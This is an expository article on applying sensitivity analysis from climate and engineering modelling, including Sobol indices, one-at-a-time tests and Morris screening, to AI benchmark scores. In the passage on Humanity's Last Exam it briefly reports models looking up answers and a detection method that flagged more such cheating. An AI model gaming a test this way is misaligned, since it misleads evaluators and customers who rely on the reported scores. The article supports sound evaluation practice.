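# Sensitivity Analysis from Climate and Engineering Models Applied to AI Evaluations

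## What an AI evaluation has in common with a computer simulation

Sensitivity analysis is the study of how a system's output depends on its inputs. In *The Future of Sensitivity Analysis*, Razavi, Jakeman and colleagues (2021) trace its roots to the statistical design of laboratory and field experiments. They date the field to the 1970s and 1980s, when computers became common enough for scientists in many disciplines to run mathematical models. A model of a river basin or a nuclear reactor contains many quantities that nobody knows exactly, and anyone who must act on the output needs to know which of them it depends on.

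In an AI evaluation, an evaluator gives a model a set of tasks, grades the results and reports a score, usually the percentage of tasks the model got right. Developers publish these scores, and customers use them to decide which model to deploy. The score depends on the model, but also on how the evaluator worded the instructions, which tools the model had and who or what did the grading. An evaluation therefore resembles a simulation in outward form, because both turn many inputs into one output.

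### From prompt to reported score

Humanity's Last Exam (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark, a fixed set of 2,500 test questions from over a hundred academic subjects. About a quarter are multiple-choice, and the rest call for a short exact answer. The evaluation software sent each question to the model with a system prompt, a standing instruction to give its reasoning and then a final answer. The model wrote its response one token (a word or fragment of a word) at a time. Language models usually draw each token at random from a list of likely candidates, and a number called the temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely ones. A second model, OpenAI's o3-mini, compared the final answer with the reference answer and accepted equivalent forms, such as a decimal in place of a fraction. The score was the share of questions that o3-mini marked correct. GPT-4o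 scored 2.7% and o1 scored 8.0%.

Later evaluators ran the same exam differently. For Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, Anthropic reported 56.8% when the model could only reason and 64.7% when it could also search the web and execute code. *Humanity's Last Exam*, a web summary of those results, lists the other settings. The software around the model (its scaffold) compressed the accumulated text every 50,000 tokens, up to a limit of 3 million. The judge was Claude Opus 4.6, which also searched the transcripts for signs that the model had looked up the answers, and Anthropic re-graded confirmed cases as wrong. The choice of check can also change the score. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic (2026) lowered a with-tools result from 53.1% to 53.0% after a better detection method flagged three more cases of cheating. Evaluators had to try both options to learn that tools raised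 Mythos Preview's score by about eight points and that the better cheating check lowered Opus 4.6's by only a tenth of a point.

Simpler benchmarks also leave choices to the evaluator. GPQA-Diamond has only 198 multiple-choice science questions, yet Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* found four public software libraries that use four different prompt templates for them, with default temperatures of 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. When such choices go unreported, disagreements between results are hard to resolve. In 2024 Anthropic reported an accuracy of 65% on GPQA-Diamond for a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whereas 16 runs by Epoch AI averaged 55%, plus or minus three points. Epoch AI attributed the gap to differences in settings but could not say which ones.

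The main settings of a typical evaluation are these:

| Setting | What the evaluator chooses | Kind of value |
|---|---|---|
| Items | Which questions, and how many | A sample |
| Prompt template | The wording around each question | Category |
| Temperature | How strongly sampling favours likely tokens | Number |
| Random seed | The starting point of the random draws | Arbitrary label |
| Scaffold | The tools, memory and loop around the model | Category |
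| Token budget | How much text the model may produce | Number |
| Judge | The model or person that grades the answers | Category |

### The score as a function of its settings

Write Y for the score of a single run and X₁ to Xₖ for the k settings. Then

Y = f(X₁, X₂, …, Xₖ) + ε

Here f is the average score a configuration would give over many repeats, where a configuration is one complete choice of values for all the settings. The term ε is replicate noise, the difference between one run's score and that average. Nobody can write f as a formula, so an evaluator can only learn about it by choosing a configuration, running the evaluation and recording Y.

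The same expression describes a simulator. A hydrologist's model of a river basin takes in soil parameters, a rainfall record and the initial state of the ground, and returns an output such as peak flow. Razavi and colleagues also count assumptions and choices of model structure as inputs, which, like prompt templates, have no natural scale. Like someone evaluating an AI, the hydrologist learns about f by running it. For most simulators, however, ε is zero, because the same inputs always produce the same output.

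Before applying the equation to an evaluation, an evaluator has to decide how to treat the random seed and the items. An evaluator who controls the seed can treat it as another X, while one who rents the model through a service without seed control has to leave it in ε. The larger question is how to treat the items, which depends on what the score is meant to measure. If a score on Humanity's Last Exam is meant to measure performance on those 2,500 questions alone, the items are a constant. If it is meant to measure expert knowledge in general, the items are one of many possible samples, and the score is less certain than it looks.

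A more specific version of the equation comes from Jo and Wilson (2025), in *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?*. They write the result on item i as

φᵢ = θᵢ + s(xᵢ) + r(h) + g(c) + … + εᵢ

where θᵢ is the model's true performance on the item, s is the effect of how the question is phrased, r the effect of sampling choices such as temperature, g the effect of context such as the system prompt, and εᵢ is noise. The separate terms make it plain that a conventional score mixes ability with the evaluator's choices. They also carry an assumption. If the best temperature depends on the system prompt, no sum of one term for each can express it, whereas the general f can.

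### How large the spread is, and where it comes from

Uncertainty analysis measures how much Y varies when the settings vary over their plausible values. Sensitivity analysis measures how much each setting contributes to that variation. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2019), in *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false*, insist on keeping the two separate. The difference matters in practice because an evaluator who runs only an uncertainty analysis may learn that a score could lie anywhere between 60% and 75% without learning which settings to control to narrow that range.

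Both analyses start from a distribution over settings, a list of the values each setting may take, with a weight for each value. The evaluator draws configurations from this distribution, runs them and collects the scores. The usual measure of the scores' spread is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. To see what one setting contributes, such as the template, the evaluator computes the average score over all runs with template A, then over all runs with template B, and so on, while the other settings vary. These averages are called conditional means. If they differ widely, the template affects the score by itself.

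Invented numbers make the arithmetic concrete. Suppose an evaluation has two settings with two values each, no replicate noise, and these scores:

| | Small token budget | Large token budget |
|---|---|---|
| Terse prompt | 60 | 61 |
| Step-by-step prompt | 58 | 75 |

With equal weight on all four configurations, the mean is 63.5 and the variance is 45.25. The conditional means are 59 and 68 for the two budgets, and the variance between them is 20.25. For the two prompts, they are 60.5 and 66.5, with a variance of 9. The remaining variance of 16 comes from an interaction between budget and prompt, because the step-by-step prompt helps only when the budget is large enough for the model to finish its reasoning. Dividing each of these three parts by the total variance gives the Sobol indices, the standard measures of variance-based sensitivity analysis.

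Now suppose the evaluator thinks large budgets are far more common in real use and gives them a weight of 90%. The four scores stay the same, but the variance between the budget means falls to about 7 and the variance between the prompt means rises to about 38. The prompt is now the more important setting, solely because the evaluator's belief about how often each budget occurs has changed.

Razavi and colleagues call the choice of input distributions one of the most critical decisions in sensitivity analysis, and warn that a poor choice can lead to wrong inferences even with the best method. In a simulation, an input such as a soil parameter has a physical meaning, and field measurements can narrow its range, but a prompt template has no true value to estimate. An evaluator might weight templates by how customers phrase their requests or by what other evaluators use, or might include every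 wording that a developer could pick to flatter a model, and each choice would measure something different. Jo and Wilson assume that every question has a distribution of natural phrasings, and define true performance as the average over it. They concede that this distribution is unknowable in practice and approximate it with reworded versions of each question. Using only a benchmark's published wording in effect puts all the weight on one phrasing. Across seven small open models and eight tasks, the score on the original wording differed systematically from the average over rewordings in 38 of 56 cases.

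### Changing one setting at a time

One way to test a model's sensitivity is to start from a default configuration, change one input, and put it back before changing the next. *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (2010) describes this as the most popular approach in the modelling literature and proves geometrically that it is inefficient. In the invented scores above, with the terse prompt and small budget as the default, the new prompt alone lowers the score by two points and the larger budget alone raises it by one. An evaluator using this method would wrongly conclude that neither matters much, because they would never run the configuration that scores 75.

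The problem grows with the number of settings. Seven settings with four values each give 16,384 configurations, and a one-at-a-time study tests only 22 of them. When the settings are numerical, the tested points lie on lines through the default, and with five settings the region they span is less than 1% of the space. Global sensitivity analysis varies all the settings together over their stated ranges, so every run provides information about every setting and interactions can be detected.

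A careful one-at-a-time experiment can still answer a narrow question well. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports one on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark in which a model completes technical tasks at a command line. The engineers kept the model, the scaffold and the tasks fixed and ran six configurations of computing resources, from strict limits on each task to no limits. The gap between the extremes was six percentage points (p < 0.01), more than the margin that often separates the leaders on such benchmarks. The experiment shows that resource limits can affect scores, but it does not give the size of the effect elsewhere, and the article suggests that the size varies. On SWE-bench, which tests the repair of real software, five times the memory added only 1.54 points. On one Terminal-Bench task, some models begin by installing a large set of statistical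 packages, which exhausts the memory under tight limits, while others write the mathematics from scratch and don't need the extra memory. The effect of the limit therefore depends on the model, which is what sensitivity analysis calls an interaction.

### Ranking and fixing

Analysts usually want one of two things from a sensitivity analysis. The first is a ranking of the inputs that contribute most to the spread, so that they can focus on those inputs. The simulation literature calls this factor prioritisation. A hydrologist might then measure the top-ranked soil parameter more accurately. If the top-ranked input in an AI evaluation is the prompt template, the evaluator cannot measure it more accurately, but can average over several templates, or agree on one with other evaluators and report it with the score.

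Evaluators often informally rank the factors that affect scores, and these rankings can conflict. Epoch AI reports that switching the scaffold changed results on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for the open model Kimi K2 Thinking, and it describes the scaffold as having the single biggest impact on performance. The same article later calls the company hosting the model the biggest factor of variance, after tests in which some hosts cut responses short or returned errors. Each statement may well hold for the experiments behind it. But those experiments used different benchmarks, and neither varied the scaffold and the host together, so they cannot show which matters more.

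Fixing means finding settings so unimportant that the evaluator can hold them at any convenient value and leave them out of later experiments. This is the more demanding claim, because a setting is safe to fix only if it has no appreciable effect, alone or in combination with others. A one-at-a-time check can miss combined effects, as it would have for both settings in the invented example. There is reason to hope that many settings qualify. Razavi and colleagues cite the "sparsity of factors" principle, a rule of thumb that only a few inputs have much influence on a given output. The principle comes from other fields, though, so an evaluator would have to confirm it for each benchmark.

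### The case for transferring the methods

*Position Paper* (Scholbeck, Moosbauer and colleagues, 2023) makes the fullest argument for applying these methods to machine learning. It describes machine learning as a chain of functions. A tuning procedure picks the hyperparameters, which are training settings such as the learning rate. A learning algorithm turns data and hyperparameters into a model, and an explanation method turns the model into an account of which features drive its predictions. A change at the start of the chain affects every later step. One of the paper's functions, c, takes a hyperparameter configuration λ and returns an estimate of the model's error on new data. In sensitivity analysis terms, λ is the input, the estimated error is the output, and c is the system under study. An AI evaluation has the same structure, but its inputs include the prompt and the judge instead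 of the learning rate and the number of layers.

Scholbeck and colleagues also complain that machine-learning researchers rebuilt tools that already existed. Variance-based sensitivity analysis splits a function into the effects of single inputs, pairs of inputs and so on, a decomposition that goes back to Hoeffding in 1948. Machine-learning researchers know it as functional ANOVA, and many don't know where it came from. "Ablation analysis", which changes hyperparameters one at a time to get from one configuration to another, closely resembles the one-at-a-time method. Simulation researchers have also spent decades on practical matters that machine-learning researchers neglected, such as testing inputs in groups to save runs, or screening with a quick method before using a slower, more accurate one.

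The paper lists several limits of its framework. Features in training data are often correlated, so an analysis that varies them freely tests the model on cases unlike any in its training data, and the decomposition of variance may no longer be unique. A prediction can be sensitive to a feature that does not cause the real outcome. The framework leaves out unsupervised learning and does not claim to cover every method of interpretation. The first two limits matter less for evaluations than for trained models, because an evaluator chooses most settings directly and can vary them independently. If the average score moves when the evaluator changes only the judge, the judge caused the movement. But the paper covers only training and explanation, so applying the framework to language-model evaluations goes beyond what it addresses.

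Reporting standards have also moved in this direction. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a template for documenting AI evaluations, includes a question on how sensitive outcomes are to prompting, scaffolding, randomness and implementation differences, and how the evaluator tested this. Educational testing has its own tradition, generalizability theory, for dividing up the variance of exam scores.

### Where an evaluation differs from a simulator

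Noise is the most obvious difference. According to Razavi and colleagues, most methods of sensitivity analysis were developed for deterministic models, and models with random outputs have received little attention. In an evaluation, each item typically ends in a pass or a fail, which Jo and Wilson treat as the toss of a biased coin. The noise in the score depends on the chance of passing each item. A model that averages 77% on the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond gets the same score on every run if it always gets the same questions right. If it has an independent 77% chance on every question, the score of a single run has a standard deviation of three percentage points. Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures on this benchmark with the open model gpt-oss and got averages from 74% to 80%. Reruns of an unchanged configuration produced the same range, so an effect of the prompt could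 not be distinguished from chance. Averaging 16 runs would cut the standard deviation to a quarter but take 16 times as much computation.

A second difference is that some of an evaluation's inputs, such as the judge and the prompt template, are categories rather than numbers. Conditional means still work, since one can average the scores under each judge as easily as under each temperature. Methods that measure slopes or interpolate between tested points need a notion of distance, and there is nothing halfway between two judges. A list of categories also has no natural limit like temperature's minimum of zero, since one can always write another prompt template.

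An evaluation also lacks governing equations. In a mechanistic hydrological model, an equation describes how soil stores and releases water. A hydrologist who finds the river flow surprisingly sensitive to a soil parameter can check that equation to see whether the response makes physical sense. A neural network has no equivalent equation. Razavi and colleagues point out that retraining a network from a different starting point may leave a wholly different group of neurons performing the same function. An evaluator who wants to know why a setting matters has to examine records of the runs or do another experiment. Anthropic's engineers did this by counting crashes separately from wrong solutions. As they relaxed the resource limits from three times the recommended level to no limits, crashes fell by 1.6 percentage points while successes rose by almost four, so fewer crashes could not fully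 explain the improvement. The extra memory had let the model try solutions that were previously out of reach, which made the benchmark easier.

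## Variance-based sensitivity analysis with Sobol indices

In the token-budget example, we divided each part of the variance by the total to get the Sobol indices. The same calculation works for any number of independent settings. Replicate noise complicates the calculation, so we set ε to zero for now and write Y = f(X₁, …, Xₖ).

### Splitting f into a mean, single effects and interactions

In another hypothetical evaluation, the evaluator uses either prompt A or prompt B and turns the model's tools either on or off. All four configurations are equally likely.

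| | Tools off | Tools on | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 60 | 64 | 62 |
| Prompt B | 62 | 78 | 70 |
| Average | 61 | 71 | 66 |

The overall mean is 66. Prompt B averages four points above it and prompt A four points below. Configurations with tools average five points above the mean, and those without tools average five points below. Adding the effects of prompt B and tools to the mean predicts 66 + 4 + 5 = 75, but that configuration scores 78. The extra three points are the interaction between prompt and tools. Prompt A without tools also scores three points above its prediction, and the other two configurations score three points below theirs.

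For any number of settings, the same bookkeeping gives

f(X₁, …, Xₖ) = f₀ + Σ fᵢ(Xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(Xᵢ, Xⱼ) + … + f₁₂…ₖ(X₁, …, Xₖ)

where

f₀ = E[Y]

fᵢ(Xᵢ) = E[Y | Xᵢ] − f₀

fᵢⱼ(Xᵢ, Xⱼ) = E[Y | Xᵢ, Xⱼ] − fᵢ(Xᵢ) − fⱼ(Xⱼ) − f₀

E[Y | Xᵢ] is the conditional mean of Y given setting i. The term for a larger group of settings is that group's conditional mean minus the overall mean and the terms for every smaller group within it. The number of terms grows quickly with the number of settings. Ten settings give 1,023 terms besides the mean, 45 of them for pairs (Puy, Lo Piano and colleagues, 2021, describing the R package *sensobol*).

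The decomposition is useful because the variances of its terms add up to the variance of Y. To see why, note that every term averages to zero over each of its own settings. The interaction in the example is +3 and −3 in each row and in each column of the table. The variance of Y is the average of (f − f₀)², and squaring the sum of terms produces the square of every term plus cross products such as 2f₁(X₁)f₂(X₂). When the settings are independent, the average of f₁(X₁)f₂(X₂) is the average of f₁ times the average of f₂, which is zero. For a product such as f₁(X₁)f₁₂(X₁, X₂), hold X₁ still. Then f₁ is a constant and f₁₂ averages to zero over X₂, so this product disappears as well. Only the squares remain:

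Var(Y) = Σ Vᵢ + Σ Vᵢⱼ + … + V₁₂…ₖ

Each V is the variance of the matching term. In the example, the variances are 4² = 16 for the prompt, 5² = 25 for the tools and 3² = 9 for the interaction. They sum to 50, which is the variance of the four scores.

### First-order and total indices

The first-order index of a setting is the share of the variance that it explains on its own:

Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / Var(Y)

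It comes to 16/50 = 0.32 for the prompt and 25/50 = 0.50 for the tools. The interaction accounts for the other 0.18.

A first-order index is also the fraction by which the variance would fall, on average, if the evaluator fixed that setting. If the evaluator fixes the tools setting, the remaining variance is 1 with tools off and 49 with tools on, an average of 25, which is half of the original 50. If the evaluator fixes the prompt instead, the remaining variance is 4 under prompt A and 64 under prompt B. The average of 34 is 32% below 50, but fixing prompt B raises the variance. Puy and colleagues explain that in a simulation, the analyst averages over an input's possible values because its true value is not yet known. An evaluator who picks the value can also look at the variance left under each choice.

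The total index measures what a setting contributes alone and through all its interactions:

STᵢ = E[Var(Y | X₋ᵢ)] / Var(Y)

X₋ᵢ stands for all the settings except i. The total index for the prompt is based on the variance that remains when the tools setting is fixed and only the prompt varies. This variance is 1 with tools off and 49 with tools on. The average is 25, which as a share of the total variance gives a total index of 0.50. For the tools, the variances are 4 and 64, so the average is 34 and the total index is 0.68. Each total index is the first-order index plus the interaction share of 0.18. The total indices add up to 1.18 because both include the interaction, while the first-order indices exclude it and add up to 0.82.

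If several organisations run this evaluation and want their scores to agree, they should probably standardise the tools first, based on the first-order indices. This halves the variance on average. If the prompt still varies, an average of 0.50 of the original variance remains, which is the prompt's total index. The interaction share of 0.18 is a reason to report results for each combination of prompt and tools, since separate averages would not show that prompt B does so well with tools.

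Only a total index near zero can justify fixing a setting at one value. The documentation of *sobol_indices* in the Python library SciPy shows why, using a standard test function of three inputs. The third input has a first-order index of zero but a total index of about 0.24, because it matters only in combination with the first. An AI evaluation would show the same pattern if a higher temperature raised scores under one scaffold and lowered them equally under another. *Global sensitivity indices for nonlinear mathematical models and their Monte Carlo estimates* (Sobol', 2001) gives a chemical example, in which two elements can each have little effect by themselves while a compound containing both has a large one.

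When a setting's total index is small but not zero, a theorem in the same paper bounds the error from fixing the setting at a randomly drawn value. The error is the average squared difference between the resulting scores and those of the full function, as a fraction of Var(Y). It is less than 3 × ST at least half the time and less than 11 × ST at least nine times in ten. For a total index of 0.01, the error is therefore below 3% of the variance at least half the time. By the same theorem, no fixed value can bring the error below ST. In the four-score example, where the prompt's total index is 0.50, using prompt A's scores in place of prompt B's gives an error equal to the entire variance.

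### From Hoeffding to Sobol'

*An annotated timeline of sensitivity analysis* (Tarantola, Ferretti and colleagues, 2024) starts in 1905 with Karl Pearson's correlation ratio, which measures how strongly one variable depends on another when the relation is not a straight line. In 1981 Bradley Efron and Charles Stein built on Wassily Hoeffding's 1948 decomposition to split the variance into terms of increasing dimension. Chemists meanwhile used the Fourier amplitude sensitivity test, a 1970s method that varies each input at its own frequency and looks for those frequencies in the output.

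Ilya Sobol', a mathematician at the Keldysh Applied Mathematics Institute in Moscow, combined the decomposition with a practical way to estimate it. In *On sensitivity estimation for nonlinear mathematical models* (1990), published in Russian, he proved a decomposition theorem and proposed an algorithm based on random sampling. An English version followed in 1993. In 2001, he called the definition of the indices "more or less evident" and considered the algorithm the main breakthrough, because it needed only values of f.

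In *Importance measures in global sensitivity analysis of nonlinear models* (1996), Toshimitsu Homma and Andrea Saltelli introduced the total index for single inputs, which replaced an unmanageable list of interactions with one number per input. Sobol' died in December 2025, aged 99. In their tribute, *Ilya M. Sobol' (1926–2025)*, Razavi, Panigrahi and Abbasnezhad (2026) argue that his question of how much each uncertain input contributes to the output's uncertainty is becoming more relevant with complex AI models. Most modellers still do not use his methods or any other global methods. In a survey of 16,513 documents, Tarantola and colleagues found that global methods accounted for roughly a fifth of the literature on sensitivity analysis.

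### Estimating the indices with two matrices

An evaluator could estimate the variance of a conditional mean directly from its definition by picking 100 values of a setting and averaging 100 runs at each, but doing this for seven settings would take 70,000 runs. The usual algorithm needs fewer runs because it reuses the same scores to estimate several indices.

1. Draw N random configurations from the stated distributions and write them as the rows of a matrix A, with one column for each of the k settings.
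2. Draw N more configurations independently and write them as a matrix B. (These letters have nothing to do with prompts A and B.)
3. For each setting i, copy matrix A and replace column i with column i of matrix B. Call this hybrid AB⁽ⁱ⁾.
4. Run the evaluation once for every row of every matrix.

Matrices A and B require N runs each, and so do the k hybrid matrices, for a total of N(k + 2) runs. With seven settings and N = 1,000, the evaluator needs 9,000 runs to estimate a first-order index and a total index for each setting.

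Here is a single row v for the four-score example:

| Matrix | Prompt | Tools | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Prompt A | Off | 60 |
| B | Prompt B | On | 78 |
| Hybrid for the prompt | Prompt B | Off | 62 |
| Hybrid for the tools | Prompt A | On | 64 |

A common estimator of the first-order index is

Sᵢ ≈ (1/N) Σᵥ f(B)ᵥ [f(AB⁽ⁱ⁾)ᵥ − f(A)ᵥ] / Var(Y)

The estimator for Vᵢ works because a row of matrix B and the same row of the hybrid share only setting i. If setting i affects the score by itself, the two rows' scores tend to be high together or low together, and the average of their product is f₀² + Vᵢ. Matching rows of B and A share no settings, so the product of their scores averages f₀². Subtracting the second average from the first leaves Vᵢ.

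For the total index, the estimator that Michiel Jansen published in 1999 is

STᵢ ≈ (1/2N) Σᵥ [f(A)ᵥ − f(AB⁽ⁱ⁾)ᵥ]² / Var(Y)

A row of matrix A and the same row of the hybrid differ only in setting i. Half the average squared difference between two independent draws equals their variance, so this sum estimates how much the score varies when only setting i changes, averaged over all the other settings, which is how the total index is defined. In the row above, the prompt contributes ½(60 − 62)² = 2 to the sum and the tools contribute ½(60 − 64)² = 8. The correct values are 25 and 34, which the estimates approach only as the evaluator averages over many rows.

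Sobol' proved that the squared difference estimates the total effect at least as precisely as the corresponding product formula, and that the product is at least as precise for the first-order effect. This justifies using a different formula for each index. *A comprehensive comparison of total-order estimators for global sensitivity analysis* (2020) calls the Jansen estimator current best practice.

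Sobol' also warned that product formulas lose accuracy when the mean is large, and recommended subtracting a rough guess of the mean from every score. With the raw scores, the row above contributes 78 × (62 − 60) = 156 to the prompt's sum, although the true Vᵢ is only 16. Subtracting 66 from every score reduces this contribution to 12 × 2 = 24. Benchmark accuracies often have a mean that is large compared with their spread, so the correction is worth making.

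With too few rows, the estimates can take impossible values. SciPy's documentation attributes negative indices to numerical error, and *Monte Carlo estimators of first-and total-orders Sobol' indices* (2020) notes that this pair of formulas can give a total index smaller than the first-order index. For a problem with only three inputs, SciPy's documentation recommends at least 4,096 rows per matrix, or 20,480 runs. That many runs takes little compute for a formula but a great deal for a benchmark in which a model works on each item for an hour.

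An evaluator with few settings and few values per setting may be able to run every configuration instead of sampling. In the example, four runs give every index exactly if there is no replicate noise. With seven settings of four values each, running every configuration takes 16,384 runs, compared with 9,216 for a two-matrix design with 1,024 rows, and the gap grows with each added setting. A numerical setting such as temperature has no complete list of values, so the evaluator has to sample it or use a grid.

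Most implementations use quasi-random numbers instead of ordinary random ones. Random points form clusters and leave gaps, whereas points in a quasi-random sequence fill the space evenly. Sobol' also devised one of the most popular quasi-random sequences. The evaluator generates points with 2k coordinates between 0 and 1, uses the first k for matrix A and the rest for matrix B, and converts each coordinate into an input value, so that a coordinate below 0.5 could mean prompt A, for example. Puy and colleagues consider quasi-random numbers the safest choice when the function's behaviour is unknown, but note that random numbers may give more accurate indices when interactions among many inputs are important.

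### Getting first-order indices from one ordinary sample

The two-matrix design requires the evaluator to run exactly the configurations in the hybrids, and each additional setting requires more runs. Gamboa, Gremaud and colleagues (2026), in *Global Sensitivity Analysis*, give the example of 99 inputs and a limit of 1,000 runs, where even a design for first-order indices alone leaves a sample of ten for each index. Their alternative estimates all the first-order indices from a single random sample, in which every run has its own independently drawn configuration.

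To find the index for the token budget, sort the n runs by token budget. Multiply each score by the score of the next run in the sorted list, and pair the last run with the first. Then

Sᵢ ≈ [(1/n) Σⱼ Yⱼ Y₍next to j₎ − Ȳ²] / Var(Y)

where Ȳ is the mean score. Neighbours in the list have almost the same token budget and unrelated values of everything else, so they stand in for the matched rows of the two-matrix design. To find the index for temperature, sort the same runs again by temperature. On a standard test function with six inputs and 700 runs in total, the mean squared errors were roughly six to nine times smaller than those of the matched design.

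This method needs a numerical setting without ties. The proof that its errors follow a normal distribution in large samples also requires f to respond smoothly to the setting. A prompt template has no order to sort by. For such categories, an older approach works better, in which the analyst groups the runs and compares the variance inside the groups with the total variance:

Sᵢ ≈ 1 − Σ Pₘ s²ₘ / s²

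Here Pₘ is the fraction of runs in group m, s²ₘ is the variance of their scores and s² is the variance of all the scores. For the prompt in the four-score example, the variances inside the groups are 4 and 64, so the index is 1 − 34/50 = 0.32, as before. *Computing Global Sensitivity Measures from Given Samples*, a web page on these estimators, describes the first-order index as the goodness of fit of a curve through the scatterplot of scores against one input. For a categorical input, the curve is a step function with one level per group, an idea the page credits to Pearson in 1905. Machine-learning researchers obtain similar shares from a random forest, a collection of decision trees fitted to past training runs.

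An analyst can apply the same formula to a numerical setting by first dividing its range into bins. Portone, Debusschere and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable extensions to given-data Sobol' index estimators*, did this for models of neural networks on analog hardware, with more than 10,000 inputs that they could not set at will. They found that the usual choice of bins with equal numbers of runs can cause substantial bias even in large samples. The setting still varies inside each bin, and the formula wrongly attributes the resulting variation in the output to the other settings. Categorical settings do not have this problem, since all the runs in a group have the same value. The paper also shows that when most of a thousand inputs have indices close to zero, noise can push the sum of the estimates far above 1. If an evaluator has logged dozens of minor settings, many small indices are therefore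 weak evidence that those settings matter.

These methods can use existing runs if the settings were varied independently. Total indices are much harder to estimate this way because they depend on pairs of runs that differ in only one setting, and a random sample with many settings contains few such pairs. Portone and colleagues report that total indices need far more samples in practice, and they omit them. An evaluator can therefore rank settings from one ordinary sample, but usually needs specially designed runs before declaring a setting safe to ignore.

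### What the indices assume

The variances add up only if the settings are independent. If evaluators mostly use prompt B when the tools are on, the product of the prompt effect and the tool effect no longer averages to zero. Part of the variance then belongs to neither setting alone, so the shares no longer cleanly measure each setting's contribution. The two-matrix design also fails, because it combines values freely and can produce hybrids that never occur or make no sense. *A new paradigm for global sensitivity analysis* (Mazo, 2026) shows that part of the framework still works when inputs are dependent. It starts from the total index, which is zero exactly when the output does not depend on an input, and defines the other indices from it without the decomposition. This definition holds for any joint distribution of the inputs, but the analyst still has to specify that distribution.

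Every index depends on the stated distribution, as the reweighted token budgets showed. Changing one setting's range changes the indices of all the others. Suppose the evaluator in the example adds a prompt C, which scores 40 without tools and 56 with them, and makes the three prompts equally likely.

| | Prompts A and B | Prompts A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the scores | 50 | 126.7 |
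| First-order index, prompt | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| First-order index, tools | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| Interaction share | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| Total index, prompt | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| Total index, tools | 0.68 | 0.35 |

The tools are unchanged, and the gap between the average scores with and without them has grown from 10 points to 12. Yet the tools' first-order index falls from 0.50 to 0.28, because the wider choice of prompts has increased the total variance much more. The tools drop from first place to second. A developer who wanted the prompt to look unimportant could test only similar prompts.

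Mazo gives an extreme case with the function sin(x₁) + x₂x₃. If x₁ can only be −π, 0 or π, and one of x₂ and x₃ is always 1 and the other −1, the output is always −1 and no input has any influence. The distribution also leaves out some of the assumptions behind a result because, as Saltelli and colleagues observe, an analyst can vary only a subset of them. An evaluator who uses one judge throughout gets no index for the judge, and the indices of the other settings still account for 100% of the variance.

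Finite variance is the easiest condition to meet. An accuracy lies between 0 and 100, so its variance cannot exceed 2,500. Outputs with no upper limit, such as the cost of a run or the time an agent takes to finish a task, may not meet the condition. If extremely long runs are common enough to make the true variance infinite, the sample variance does not converge as the evaluator adds runs, and the indices have no fixed value to approach. The usual confidence intervals also require a finite fourth moment (the average of Y⁴), which bounded scores always have. Gamboa and colleagues note this requirement, and *Nested Simulation Methods for Sobol' Index Estimation* (2026) assumes it from the start.

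Whether variance is the right quantity to divide up depends on the decision the evaluation is meant to inform. Puy and colleagues caution that variance may be a poor measure of uncertainty when the output distribution is highly skewed or has several peaks. Scores from an agent evaluation can easily have two peaks if some configurations crash and score near zero. Gamboa and colleagues make a similar point about analysts who care about the median or extremes of the output instead of its mean.

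Suppose a company will deploy the model in the original two-prompt example only if it scores above 75. If we replace each score with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, only prompt B with tools gets a 1, and the decomposition assigns a third of the variance to the prompt, a third to the tools and a third to their interaction. The tools mattered more for the score, but the two settings matter equally for the decision. This result depends on the threshold. At 63, prompt A with tools would also pass, and the tools would be the only setting with any effect. Measures that compare whole output distributions don't require a threshold.

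## Morris screening and measures that use the whole distribution

The two-matrix design needed 9,000 runs for seven settings, and its Sobol indices describe the spread of the scores only by its variance. Morris screening ranks seven settings with about 80 runs, but does not measure the share of variance that each one explains. Borgonovo's delta and the PAWN index compare whole distributions of scores instead of relying on variance.

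### Elementary effects along random paths

Max Morris introduced Morris screening in *Factorial Sampling Plans for Preliminary Computational Experiments* (1991) for deterministic models with a moderate to large number of inputs. The analyst changes one input at a time, but from many random starting points instead of a single default. The analyst does not need to assume that only a few inputs matter, that the output always rises or always falls as an input increases, or that a simple polynomial approximates the model.

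The analyst rescales each numerical setting to run from 0 to 1 and allows it p equally spaced levels. With four levels, these are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Every move has the same length Δ, usually p/[2(p − 1)], which is 2/3 for four levels. The elementary effect of setting i at a configuration X is

dᵢ(X) = [f(X₁, …, Xᵢ + Δ, …, Xₖ) − f(X₁, …, Xᵢ, …, Xₖ)] / Δ

*Derivative based global sensitivity measures* (2014) describes this ratio as a derivative approximated with a large step. If temperature ranges from 0 to 1.5, one step raises it by 1, which is 2/3 of the range. If the score then rises from 70 to 74, the elementary effect is 4 divided by 2/3, or 6 points over the full range.

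To collect these effects, the evaluator follows random paths across the grid:

1. Draw a random configuration and run it.
2. Move one setting by a step, up or down, and run the new configuration. The change in score divided by the signed step is the elementary effect.
3. Leave that setting at its new value and move another one, in random order, until every setting has moved once.
4. Start a new path from another random configuration, and repeat until there are r paths.

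Each run in the middle of a path is used in two comparisons, so a path takes k + 1 runs to give one elementary effect per setting, and r paths take r(k + 1) runs. Campolongo, Cariboni and Saltelli (2007), in *An effective screening design for sensitivity analysis of large models*, give 10 to 50 as the typical number of paths. Seven settings need 80 runs with 10 paths and 160 with 20. *An Open Reliability Atlas of Sensitivity and Failure Modes in the Pulse* (2026) used the 160-run version on seven inputs of a physiology simulator. For a model with 12 inputs, *Application of sensitivity analysis in building energy simulations* (2012) gives a minimum of 14,000 runs for a variance-based analysis, about a hundred times as many as Morris screening needs.

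Ten random paths can leave large regions of the grid untested. Campolongo and colleagues generate 500 to 1,000 candidate paths but run the model only on the ten or so that lie farthest apart, which improves coverage without adding runs. *Space-Filling One-Factor-At-A-Time Designs* (2026) notes that the R package *sensitivity* includes both the random version and this one.

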